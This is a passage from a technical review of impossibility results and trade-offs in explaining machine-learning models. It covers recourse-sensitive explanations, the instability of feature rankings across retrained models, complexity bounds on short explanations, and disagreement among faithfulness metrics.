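They do show how particular methods fail. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, is always continuous. For the function x² it gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0, even though moving in either direction would raise the output. In a small experiment, they made 53 grey icons of a person against a background and used several methods to explain the checker's decisions about them. On one rejected icon, every method produced a flat map. The gradient methods gave each pixel zero,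 SHAP gave each a barely visible negative value, and LIME gave either zero or a large positive value everywhere, depending on how it divided up the image. Following any of these maps would have left the contrast unchanged.

Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity to keep the useful advice, which seems right. A counterfactual explanation that always points to the nearest acceptable photograph jumps only at z = 0. Someone at 0.01 is told to lighten the person, and someone at −0.01 is told to darken the person. They may find the difference odd, but both pieces of advice work. A continuous method must leave someone between those two values without useful advice.

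### When advice can be both useful and stable

The conflict disappears if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two acceptable inputs stays inside the set. Each rejected input then has exactly one nearest acceptable input, which moves continuously as the rejected input moves. Fokkema and colleagues prove that an explanation pointing to this nearest input is both recourse sensitive and continuous, provided the user wants a particular decision and can change any feature. A linear classifier meets the convexity condition, and so does a check that accepts blood pressures between 90 and 120. People below that range are advised to raise their blood pressure and people above it to lower it, and the advised change shrinks to zero at the edge of the range. The photograph checker doesn't meet the condition because its acceptable set is in two pieces, with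 the rejected users between them.

For users who can change only one feature, they show that a continuous method exists if and only if everyone who can succeed can be given a suitable instruction (raise a feature, lower it or stay put) in a way that meets two requirements. Groups told to move in different directions must not touch, and nobody who has to move can be at the edge of the group that stays put. In the blood-pressure case, the people who are already acceptable separate the two groups that must move, but nobody separates them in the photograph case.

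One can also change the form of the explanation. The instruction "increase the contrast" is correct for every rejected photograph, because the program's decision depends on the size of z, not its sign. Fokkema and colleagues suggest using derived features like contrast to explain models that are linear in them, though the user then has to work out how to produce the change. They also suggest listing all the directions that work. The list would contain both directions at z = 0.4 and only one at z = 0.6, so it still changes suddenly, but the remaining direction was already on the list. They offer both ideas as preliminary.

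### Two good models, opposite orders

Retraining stability is a different problem because the model itself changes. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose training loss is within some margin ε of the best.

A small example shows how two of its members can rely on different features. Let a and b be two features, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.98. Suppose the outcome is 1.5a + 1.5b plus noise, and take two models:

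F = 2a + b

G = a + 2b

F differs from the best model by 0.5(a − b), and G differs from it by −0.5(a − b). Since a and b are nearly equal, the variance of a − b is only 2(1 − 0.98) = 0.04, and each model's average squared error is 0.01 higher than the best model's. The features explain a variance of about 8.9 in the outcome, so this increase would be hard to notice. Yet F relies twice as much on a as on b, while G relies twice as much on b as on a.

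Caraker and colleagues show that no ranking can meet three requirements for such a pair. A faithful ranking puts *a* above *b* whenever the model gives more importance to *a*, and *b* above *a* whenever it gives more to *b*. A stable ranking is the same for every model. A full ranking must put one of the two above the other. Suppose it puts *a* above *b*. Stability requires the same order for *G*, but *G* gives more importance to *b*, so faithfulness requires the opposite order. Putting *b* above *a* leads to the same contradiction for *F*.

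They measure importance across a whole data set, for example by the average absolute SHAP value, but the same argument applies to one applicant's attributions.

The proof is correct and almost immediate. Caraker and colleagues require that a stable ranking not depend on the model, so it can't agree with two models that disagree. They concede in an appendix that this requirement makes the result "trivially impossible" to avoid once models conflict. The harder question is when training produces such models.

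They give one clear case, in which two features play interchangeable roles in the data. Swapping the two inputs in any good model that favours one feature gives a model that predicts equally well and favours the other. They also claim that ordinary training on correlated, interchangeable features must produce both kinds of model, but this relies on a step they call informal and needs some source of randomness. When they turned off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a popular program for fitting tree models, every seed gave the same ranking. The instability came back when they kept the seed fixed and varied the training rows, as happens when a bank updates its data.

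### How unevenly one model divides the credit

Caraker and colleagues also try to predict how lopsided a single model will be. Their main result concerns gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. Suppose two features have correlation ρ and the first tree happens to split on income. That split also uses up most of what the debt-to-income ratio could have contributed, because the two overlap. Only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the second feature's variance is left for later trees to use. From this they derive the number of splits that each feature gets among T trees:

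income: T / (2 − ρ²)

debt-to-income ratio: (1 − ρ²)T / (2 − ρ²)

If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio between the two importances is 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.8 and T = 100, income gets about 74 splits and the debt-to-income ratio about 26, a ratio of 2.8. With a different seed, training might start with the debt-to-income ratio, and the two numbers would be reversed.

Their own measurements are far from this formula when the correlation is high. They counted splits in XGBoost models with trees of different depths:

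| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Depth 1 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |

The formula assumes that one feature's splits capture all of its signal, but a single split divides the data into only two groups, so it captures only part of the signal. For trees of depth 1, Caraker and colleagues get a better fit with 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is about 0.6. This lowers the ratio at ρ = 0.8 from 2.8 to about 1.6. At depth 3, the ratio hardly depends on the correlation.

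Caraker and colleagues, who are independent researchers, checked 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof, and found two inconsistencies in their original assumptions. The impossibility proof assumes only that the conflicting models exist, so the verification is enough to establish it. The ratio, however, depends on axioms about how boosting distributes its splits. Lean can confirm that the formula follows from those axioms, but not that XGBoost satisfies them, and the table suggests that it often doesn't.

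They give an infinite ratio at any positive correlation for the Lasso, a linear model whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They reason that the Lasso keeps one feature from each correlated group and drops the rest. That can happen with near-duplicates, but it isn't true in general. With two equally useful features and a light penalty, the Lasso shrinks both coefficients equally and keeps both. For random forests, which train their trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. They tested neither result on data.

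A ratio close to 1 also doesn't make a ranking stable. If one forest gives two features importances of 0.501 and 0.499, a full ranking still has to put one first, and the next forest may reverse the order.

### How often retraining changes the order

What matters for the order is the average gap Δ between two features' importances, compared with σ, the standard deviation of that gap across retrained models. If the gap varies roughly like a normal distribution, one retrained model reverses the average order with probability

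Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The probability is 50% when Δ is zero, 31% when Δ is half of σ and about 2% when it is twice σ. Correlation makes σ larger, but a large enough Δ still protects the order.

Caraker and colleagues found both situations in a breast-cancer data set. The features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped in 48% of cases. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance flipped in 2%. They found three correlated pairs and no unstable ones in 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender. Some of the breast-cancer instability came from the experiment itself, because each seed also changed the data used to compute the explanations. When they held those data fixed, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

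Their best-known figure is that 52 of 77 public data sets, or 68%, were unstable. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each data set and looked at every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a data set as unstable if any such pair had a flip rate above 10%, meaning that at least 3 of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about the pair's order. The unstable share was 35% among data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the others.

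The paper's introduction describes this result as the "most important feature" changing in 68% of data sets, but the survey did not measure that. A data set would have counted toward the 68% even if only its 40th and 41st features had swapped places.

Caraker and colleagues also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because the survey had limited power. They give the power as 60% in one place and 32% in another, and their appendix shows that these are the chances of detecting a pair whose true flip rate is 15% and 10%, respectively. But low power for one pair doesn't make the count of data sets conservative, because each correlated pair gives a data set another chance to be counted. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% passes the test 7.5% of the time. If a data set had 30 such pairs and they were independent, at least one would pass about 90% of the time. This probably also explains part of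 the difference between small and large data sets. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common, but the true share of affected data sets could be higher or lower than 68%.

Caraker and colleagues' example of income and the debt-to-income ratio swapping places needs similar caution. They write that each can come first in about half of 20 retrainings, so the main reason in a rejected applicant's letter would depend on the seed. But in their own simulation of 10,000 applicants, where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, the order flipped in 8% of cases. A second simulation is more worrying. When they split income into five correlated features, including salary and bonus, 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants got a different top reason depending on which of 25 models was used. That figure seems to count anyone whose top reason differed in at least one model, so a single retraining would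 be less likely to change a given applicant's reason.

### Averaging over many models

The proposed remedy, DASH, is to train M models with different seeds, compute each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and average the results across models. If the difference between two features is not statistically significant, DASH treats them as tied, giving up a full ranking in exchange for stability.

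Averaging over M models helps because it reduces the standard deviation of the gap from σ to σ/√M. In a test on synthetic data, single models flipped the order of pairs of correlated features in 16% to 19% of cases, compared with 3% to 4% for averages over 25 models. Resampling the SHAP calculation for one model made no difference, because most of the variation came from training.

To get the order of two features right 95% of the time, one needs about

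M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models, rounded up, where 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. Suppose income has an average importance of 0.50, the debt-to-income ratio 0.40, and the gap between them a standard deviation of 0.20. Then σ²/Δ² is 0.04/0.01 = 4, and 11 models are enough. If the gap is only 0.03, the formula gives 121. If it is zero, no number of models will produce a stable order, and a tie is the right answer.

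Caraker and colleagues advise estimating Δ and σ from a pilot run of five models. In the first example, the estimated gap would have a standard error of 0.20/√5, or about 0.09, nearly as large as the gap itself (0.10). A pilot that small could easily lead to using far too many models or far too few. The rule for ties is also stricter than the formula. With 11 models the expected test statistic is about 1.7, below the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the result would still be a tie more often than not.

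For the worst pair in the breast-cancer data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula requires averaging about 120 models. Averages over 25 models still flipped in 30% of cases. Caraker and colleagues report that averages over 50 never flipped, although their formula predicts flips in about 14% of cases at that size. But they trained only 50 models, so if they sampled without replacement, every sample of 50 contained the same models and its average could not have flipped.

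The paper shows other signs that it needed more checking. One table gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero for what looks like the same setting, two features with a correlation of 0.9 and a fixed difference in their true effects. Its account of Bilodeau and colleagues is also wrong, as noted earlier. The case for averaging depends only on the fact that averages vary less than single values, so these problems don't affect it. But the paper's specific numbers are best treated as rough until someone else reproduces them.

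### Which model the average describes

A bank that uses this remedy trains 25 models to produce the explanation but uses only one of them to make decisions. Suppose 12 of the models rely entirely on income and 13 entirely on the debt-to-income ratio. Averaging their explanations gives the two features about equal importance, although none of the 25 models uses both. The bank would tell an applicant rejected by an income-only model that both features counted, and the applicant might pay off a debt without improving their chances.

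Caraker and colleagues accept that the average describes what models trained this way tend to learn, not what one model learned. They point out that a single model with a fixed seed always gives the same ranking, so the conflict appears only when someone retrains or compares models. To find faults in the model in use, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about the unstable pairs. The same advice seems right for a rejected applicant, who is asking about the model that made the decision.

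The average better suits someone who wants to learn about the data. A medical researcher who asks which measurements are associated with a disease has no special interest in the model that one particular random seed produced. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) reports that considering a set of models instead of one can bring attributions closer to the "ground truth". Ties are useful here too. According to Caraker and colleagues, Laberge and colleagues looked for consensus across sets of good models in 2023 and found only a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked.

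A bank could also remove the mismatch by making its decisions with the average of the 25 models, though Caraker and colleagues leave the deployed model unchanged. SHAP is linear, so the SHAP values of an averaged model are the averages of the individual models' SHAP values. The explanation would then be faithful to the model in use, and it would change little if the bank retrained all 25. The bank would have to run 25 models for every decision and average the signed values for each applicant, instead of the absolute values that DASH uses. Two features with equal roles would still be nearly tied, so their order in a full ranking could still change with retraining.

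## Proofs about short explanations of complex models

The conflicts described so far involve attributions, but some proofs apply to explanations in any form, including a paragraph of English or a short program, because they concern only length. An explanation that lets its reader work out everything a model does must contain as much information as the model's behaviour, so no short explanation can do this when that behaviour is complicated enough.

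These proofs concern complete faithfulness. An explanation is completely faithful if a reader could use it to reproduce the model's behaviour exactly. It is partially faithful if everything it says is true of the model but it omits some behaviour. For example, "The model rejects everyone under 18" is partially faithful to a credit model that has this rule and a thousand others.

### Counting short programs

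In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures a function's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The same measure applies to strings. A very short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but a million coin flips almost never have a program much shorter than the flips themselves. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant.

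Rao defines an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, so simplicity conflicts with accuracy almost by definition. If the shortest program that computes a model is 10,000 bits long, any shorter program computes a different function and so disagrees with the model on at least one input.

Nearly all decision functions of many features have no short exact explanation, because there are far more functions than short programs. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million possible loan applicants, and so about 2^1,000,000 ways of accepting some and rejecting the others. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of k bits or fewer, so programs of up to 1,000 bits can describe fewer than 2^1,001 of these functions. But training doesn't pick functions at random, and a model with many parameters can still have a short description. For example, a network with a billion parameters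 that only checks whether a number is even can be explained exactly in one sentence.

The disagreement between a short explanation and the model may also be tiny. Suppose a model approves everyone whose income exceeds their debts, except for one applicant in a million, whom it treats arbitrarily. An exact description has to list the exceptions, but the short rule "approve if income exceeds debts" matches the model for 99.9999% of applicants.

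Rao also gives bounds for models with limited slope. The length of the explanation grows exponentially with the number of features, but only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. Writing the model as a table shows why. With ten steps per feature, the table has 1,000 cells for three features and 10 billion for ten. Halving the step size for three features multiplies the number of cells by only eight. A local explanation needs only the cells around one applicant, so it can be much shorter.

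Rao concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error all at once. This is right if "unrestricted" means that developers may deploy any function, since some functions have no good short approximation. But the conclusion doesn't show that a particular bank's credit model is one of those functions.

### Good models in complicated environments

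Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that a model must contain a lot of information to perform well in a complicated environment, and that a completely faithful explanation must contain that information too.

They measure performance by perplexity. If the model gives the correct output y a probability of Q(y|x) for the input x, the perplexity is 1/Q(y|x), and its base-2 logarithm is measured in bits. A correct output given probability 1/8 has a log perplexity of 3 bits, and one given probability 1 has a log perplexity of 0. They measure the environment's complexity by C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. An explanation of the model at x is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability the model gives to every possible output, to any desired precision.

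Let ℓ be the length of that explanation in bits. Averaging over the inputs and correct outputs in the environment, they prove that

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model or the environment.

In the proof, a sender conveys the correct answer to a receiver who already knows the question. The sender transmits the explanation, from which the receiver can calculate the model's probabilities. Both can then use a code that gives likely answers short codewords, and the codeword for the correct answer needs at most about 4 bits more than its log perplexity. The explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoding program together make up a program that produces the answer, so their total length is at least C(y|x), the length of the shortest such program. The term 2 log(ℓ + 1) accounts for the extra bits that mark where the explanation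 ends.

Some invented round numbers show when the bound matters. All are in bits, and the last column ignores c:

| Task | Complexity of the correct output | Log perplexity of a good model | Shortest explanation the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 1,000 fair coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Recite one fixed, patternless string | 1,000 | 0 | about 980 |
| A mixture of the two | 1,000 | 400 | about 580 |

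The coin flips are as complex as the fixed string, but "every flip is fair" is a short and completely faithful explanation of the best model. So a complex environment doesn't by itself force a long explanation. The correct outputs must also be hard for any short program to produce, yet easy for the model to predict. The fixed string is a version of Suzuki and Wang's example, which shows that this gap can be arbitrarily large. A faithful explanation there is long because it has to contain the string the model has memorised.

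### How much the bound rules out

Suzuki and Wang don't estimate the gap for any real task. They write that their measure of the environment has "little hope of being computable in practice". They hypothesize that probably no short program can write good text, since computers wrote poor text until language models became large. That is plausible, but engineers may not have tried the shortest program that works.

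For any one question, the bound also can't require an explanation much longer than the answer, a limit they don't discuss. A program can always produce an answer by containing it word for word, so C(y|x) can exceed the answer's length only by a constant. If a chatbot's reply has 1,000 characters, the bound can require roughly 1,000 characters of explanation at most. If a credit model answers yes or no, the bound requires nothing once c is taken into account. "Approved with probability 0.7" is then a completely faithful explanation in their sense, because it gives the probability of every output for that applicant. Günther and colleagues use a model's own prediction as their example of an "explanation" that is perfectly faithful and useless.

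An explanation of the whole model might have to be much longer than an explanation for any single input. Suzuki and Wang point out only that it must be at least as long, up to a constant. One could get a stronger bound by treating a million loan applications as one input and the million correct decisions as one output, since a single explanation would have to cover them all. The ceiling would rise from one bit to a million, but the actual gap would still be unknown.

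A model's own code and parameters also count as a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. A person reading English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the model would take about 14 years. The length of the shortest faithful explanation is between the lower bound and 56 billion bits, but the theorem doesn't give the exact figure.

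These proofs use length as a proxy for interpretability, which is reasonable for proving impossibility, because if every faithful explanation is too long to read, none is interpretable. Suzuki and Wang answer the objection that a long text can be easy to understand if it is regular. A regular text has a short equivalent, such as "write 01 a million times", so if no short explanation exists, no regular one does either. However, a short explanation is not necessarily interpretable, because a short program can be very hard to understand.

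Using length this way also ignores what the reader already knows. "It replies in formal French" is a short explanation for someone who knows French. In the theorem, that knowledge is part of the fixed program that interprets the explanation. A longer program makes c larger and the bound weaker, so the bound limits the explanation and the reader's prior knowledge together.

Suzuki and Wang advise regulators to assume that explanations of AI will always be incomplete. This is probably good advice for large language models, but it depends more on their hypothesis about short programs than on the inequality.

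### One formula for several cases

A much simpler conflict arises when one explanation has to cover several related inputs. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, imagine a doctor whose AI system recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive test results, A, B and C. The explanation gives them weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor asks what the system would recommend without C. The remaining weights add up to 2 units, but the system recommends 3, and the new explanation gives A and B weights of 1.5 each. The weights in each explanation add up to the recommended dose, but the doctor can't use the first explanation to predict the second.

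Their proof concerns removal-based explanations, such as SHAP and LIME, which run the model on versions of an input with some features removed. With n features there are 2^n versions. The explanation of each version is a function g, which may have these properties:

- Interpretability: g belongs to a set of functions that the user considers simple enough, such as sums with one weight per feature.
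- Consistency: g is the same function for every version. Lundberg and Lee use the word for a different property.
- Efficiency: g gives the model's own output for the version it explains. For a sum of attributions, this is completeness.

Zhang and colleagues called the conflict the "Impossible Trinity" in work presented at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. If one function g matches the model on every version, then g is the model. So unless the model is already simple enough, an explanation must lack at least one of the properties, and SHAP's explanations lack consistency.

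They propose keeping consistency and weakening efficiency to a partial faithfulness they call truthfulness. The user chooses which terms the formula may contain, such as single features and products of two features. The explanation must get those terms right but may leave out the rest.

A truthful explanation can still leave out everything a model does. For example, a model might take two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 1 if present and −1 if absent, and output their product, x₁x₂. If the explanation must be a weighted sum of the single features, the truthful weights are both zero, which leaves the explanation empty. Allowing the product x₁x₂ as a term makes the explanation exact.

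More terms make a formula more accurate but also longer. Zhang and colleagues ran tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and divided each image into 16 regions. A formula with terms only for single regions has up to 17 numbers. Adding pairs raises the maximum to 137, and adding triples raises it to 697. An exact formula could need 65,536. Their method, Harmonica, had an average error of 0.246 on terms of up to three regions, compared with 2.023 for SHAP. But SHAP has no terms for pairs or triples, so part of the improvement comes from allowing a longer explanation. Their largest improvement was an error 31.8 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients. It came from using nine formulas for different versions of the image, which also gives up some consistency.

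### Short explanations that remain possible

Suzuki and Wang's theorem doesn't depend on the training method, so it also covers models that are interpretable by design. In an environment where the theorem requires any completely faithful explanation of a well-performing model to be long, a language model that predicts through named concepts can't both perform well and have a short one. A list of five rules is its own short, completely faithful explanation, so it must perform badly in that environment.

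They see two ways around this problem. One is to use a simpler surrogate model and accept worse performance. The other is to explain only the parts of the model's behaviour that matter for the application, where a short explanation can be exactly right. For example, the earlier question of whether 10% more income would have got an applicant approved has a one-word answer, however complicated the model is.

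Günther and colleagues show which short explanations are informative even about very complex models. As described earlier, an explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that the user still considers possible. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 50,000 and no missed payments", together with the share of applicants meeting it who get the same decision. If that share is 100%, the anchor is called perfect, and it is informative even about decision trees of unlimited depth, provided the rule covers a group with positive probability.

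By their definition, an anchor that holds for 99% of the group is uninformative about such trees. A deep tree can isolate its exceptions in tiny branches, so it can still fit any decisions on a finite sample of the group. The definition seems too strict a test of usefulness, because someone who picks an applicant at random from that group can expect the stated decision 99% of the time.

Counterfactual explanations can similarly be weak or strong. A weak one shows the applicant some change that would reverse the decision, while a strong one guarantees that the change is the smallest that would do so. Only strong counterfactuals are informative about arbitrarily deep trees or arbitrary continuous functions. Practical software produces weak ones because it searches for a nearby example without proving that it is the nearest.

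A gradient can also be uninformative about a model that has a good short approximation. Günther and colleagues consider functions that stay very close to a straight line but may have tiny, steep wiggles. The line describes such a function almost perfectly, but the gradient at one input may reflect only a wiggle. As mentioned earlier, one remedy is to certify that the explanation holds nearby. This works for gradients if the user also knows a limit on how steep the model can be.

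These guarantees are short to state, but someone has to verify them. For a decision tree, one can check every branch that overlaps an anchor's rule. If one can only run the model, testing can't prove that an anchor is perfect over a continuous range of incomes. If 1,000 randomly chosen applicants who meet the rule all get the same decision, one can be 95% confident only that less than about 0.3% of all applicants who meet the rule are exceptions.

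## Measurements of how the properties trade off in practice

An impossibility proof needs only one model on which a method fails, so it doesn't show how often methods fail on the models people actually train. Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues and a survey of 77 data sets by Caraker and colleagues each measured one kind of failure. A trade-off is harder to measure because it requires scoring at least two properties, and faithfulness alone has many scores that disagree.

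### Smoothing an unstable explanation

A neural network's gradient often differs a lot between nearly identical inputs. The usual remedy is to average an explanation over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with the gradient. This smoothing makes explanations more stable but might make them less faithful, since averaging over a wide enough range would give nearly every input the same explanation.

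In 2019, Yeh and colleagues showed that modest smoothing can improve both properties. A nearly straight line with tiny, steep wiggles, like the functions that Günther and colleagues consider, shows how:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

At x = 0 the slope is 11, and at x = 0.003 it is about −9. Someone who uses the slope at 0 to predict the effect of lowering x by 1 expects the output to fall by 11, but it falls by about 1. Averaging the slopes over a neighbourhood gives about 1, which is more stable and predicts this change much better. But if x falls by only 0.0001, the slope at 0 gives the right answer and the average slope underestimates the change by a factor of 11.

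Yeh and colleagues prove that the infidelity of a smoothed explanation is at most

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the original explanation nearby. C₁ is small if the model responds to a given change in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood, relative to the size of the explanation's errors. C₂ is small if the errors at neighbouring points have opposite signs and cancel out. The bound is useful only if C₁ is below ¼, since otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. If C₁ is 0.04, for example, smoothing is sure to help when C₂ is below 0.6.

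They also measured both properties on image classifiers. Each cell below gives max-sensitivity (their measure of instability), then infidelity. Lower is better for both.

| Explanation | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 / 2.38 | 1.15 / 15.99 | 1.16 / 0.25 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.28 / 1.89 | 1.15 / 13.94 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 / 1.88 | 1.08 / 16.03 | 0.93 / 0.24 |
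| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.26 / 1.72 | 0.90 / 15.90 | 0.48 / 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.35 / 1.20 | 0.93 / 5.78 | not reported |
| Square | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.99 / 2.27 | 1.33 / 0.04 |

Smoothing never made infidelity or instability worse. Yeh and colleagues write that it improved both in every case, which is slightly too strong, because the gradient's instability on CIFAR-10 stayed at 1.15. On ImageNet, smoothing halved the instability but barely changed the infidelity. They designed the "Square" attribution to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed from the image. It has the lowest infidelity on all three data sets, but on ImageNet it is also the least stable method they tested. So even in these results, the two properties can conflict when comparing different methods.

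Tan and Tian (2023) proved in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and they reported supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which guarantees an improvement only under certain conditions. In the example above, whether smoothing helps or hurts depends on the size of the change the user asks about.

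Smoothing can also hide real differences between models. Bansal (2020), in *SAM The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters*, compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to ignore small malicious changes to pixels. The two had different gradient maps, but several methods for removing noise made the maps about 1.5 times more similar. Someone who saw only the smoothed maps could wrongly conclude that the classifiers work alike.

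Whether smoothing an explanation makes it more or less faithful can depend on how faithfulness is measured. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that its smoothing method, MeTFA, slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on the usual measures but raised it significantly on new measures proposed in the same paper.

More recent work attributes much of the instability in explanations to the model itself. Mehrpanah (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, traces complicated gradient maps to the sharp bends of ReLU networks, and argues that replacing the network with a smoother stand-in makes the map simpler but less faithful to the original network. An unstable explanation may accurately describe an unstable model, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) proposes a measure meant to distinguish this case from a flaw in the explanation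 method.

If the model causes the problem, its developers can retrain it to be smoother. Tan and Tian prove that making a model robust also makes its explanations robust, and Chen and colleagues describe training against malicious inputs as a way to improve both stability and faithfulness. But retraining changes the model that people wanted explained, and an outside auditor can't do it.

### One explanation, several verdicts on its faithfulness

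Comparisons of attribution methods now often score several properties together. *VARSHAP* (2025), which introduces a variant of SHAP, uses three measures each for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The new method did best on complexity, meaning its explanations were the most concise, and different methods did well on different properties. The researchers tuned the measures' settings to get a suitable spread of scores, which makes the ranking harder to apply to other work. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) evaluates five properties, including faithfulness, continuity and agreement with human explanations, but not agreement between explanations of different models.

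Averaging such scores makes sense only if measures with the same name measure the same thing, and measures of faithfulness don't. On MNIST, SHAP's infidelity is more than twice Square's when the input is changed by removing squares, but SHAP had the lowest infidelity when Yeh and colleagues used the changes that define SHAP. The choice of changes can therefore largely determine which method scores best. Sarpong and Commey also note that some evaluations score faithfulness by checking whether the attributions add up to the output difference, a test that every method with completeness passes automatically.

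Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, ask why these measures disagree and how to justify choosing between them. They begin with three measures. Let s(x) be the score the model gives to the output being explained, and let R be the set of features the explanation singles out.

- Infidelity is the measure of Yeh and colleagues, the average squared error of the changes in score that an attribution predicts. Lower is better.
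- Sufficiency is the fall in score when only the features in R remain: s(x) − s(R alone). Lower is better, because a small fall means that R is nearly enough to support the output.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall in score when the features in R are gone: s(x) − s(x without R). Higher is better, because a large fall means that the output depends on R.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations differently even for a simple credit model. Suppose the model gives 6 points for a high salary or large savings, with nothing extra for having both, and 4 points for a clean payment history. An applicant with all three scores 10. One explanation of this score names the salary, and another names the payment history.

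The applicant's full score is 10. The salary alone would earn 6 points and the payment history alone would earn 4, so they fall short of the full score by 4 and 6. These shortfalls are their sufficiency scores, and the salary is the better explanation because its shortfall is smaller. Removing the salary would leave the score at 10 because of the savings, while removing the payment history would reduce it to 6. The comprehensiveness scores are these drops of 0 and 4, and a larger drop is better, so this measure favors the payment history. Both results are correct, and they differ because the salary is enough to earn most of the score but the score doesn't depend on it.

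Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four features in which all three measures disagree. The model's full score is 20, and removing the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, R contains the two features with the largest attributions.

| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
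|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is the best of the three on one measure. The top attribution perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet it is the worst on the other two measures, which remove features in pairs. The model is ordinary in that no feature ever lowers the score. The example proves that such reversals are possible but doesn't show how common they are. For evidence from real models, Shanklin and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues, who in 2020 applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for image explanations and found that the measures did not capture the same notion.

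Their own account splits each measure into three choices:

1. The comparisons: which altered inputs to run the model on. Infidelity uses a chosen distribution of changes, while sufficiency uses a single input that contains only R.
2. The assessment: which response by the model counts in the explanation's favour. For comprehensiveness it is a large fall in the score, and for infidelity it is a change close to the predicted one.
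3. The aggregation: how to combine the assessments into one number. Most measures take an average, but one called faithfulness correlation asks how closely the predicted and actual changes rise and fall together.

They rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model, but a list of numbers has no definite meaning on its own. People can read it as predictions, as a ranking or as a way to pick out the top few features, and each reading needs its own test. The right test depends on what people will use the explanation for. Shanklin and colleagues work through the choice of test for the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

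This seems a better response than searching for a single correct measure. But it gives developers more room to choose a test that their explanations happen to pass, so Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report and defend the three choices. The account covers only attributions and selected sets of features, and only tests that run a fixed model on altered inputs. It leaves out tests that retrain the model after removing features, and it doesn't settle what should replace a removed feature.

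### Randomised models and planted features

One way around the disagreement is to set a minimum standard that any faithful explanation should meet. Adebayo and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones, which destroys what the network has learned, and checking whether the explanations changed. Several popular methods produced much the same picture as before, so the picture could hardly have shown what the network had learned.

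Yeh and colleagues repeated the check in a milder form, randomising only the final layer of a large image classifier. They compared how the explanations ranked the pixels before and after, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Integrated Gradients | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With signs | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
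| Ignoring signs | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

All the methods pass if people keep the signs of the attributions, but most do badly if people ignore the signs, as they often do in heat maps. This is probably because the sizes of the attributions largely reflect edges in the image, which the unchanged lower layers still respond to, while the signs depend on the final layer. The check therefore tests how people display an attribution as well as how they compute it. Passing is also weak evidence in a method's favor, because an explanation made of new random numbers each time would pass perfectly.

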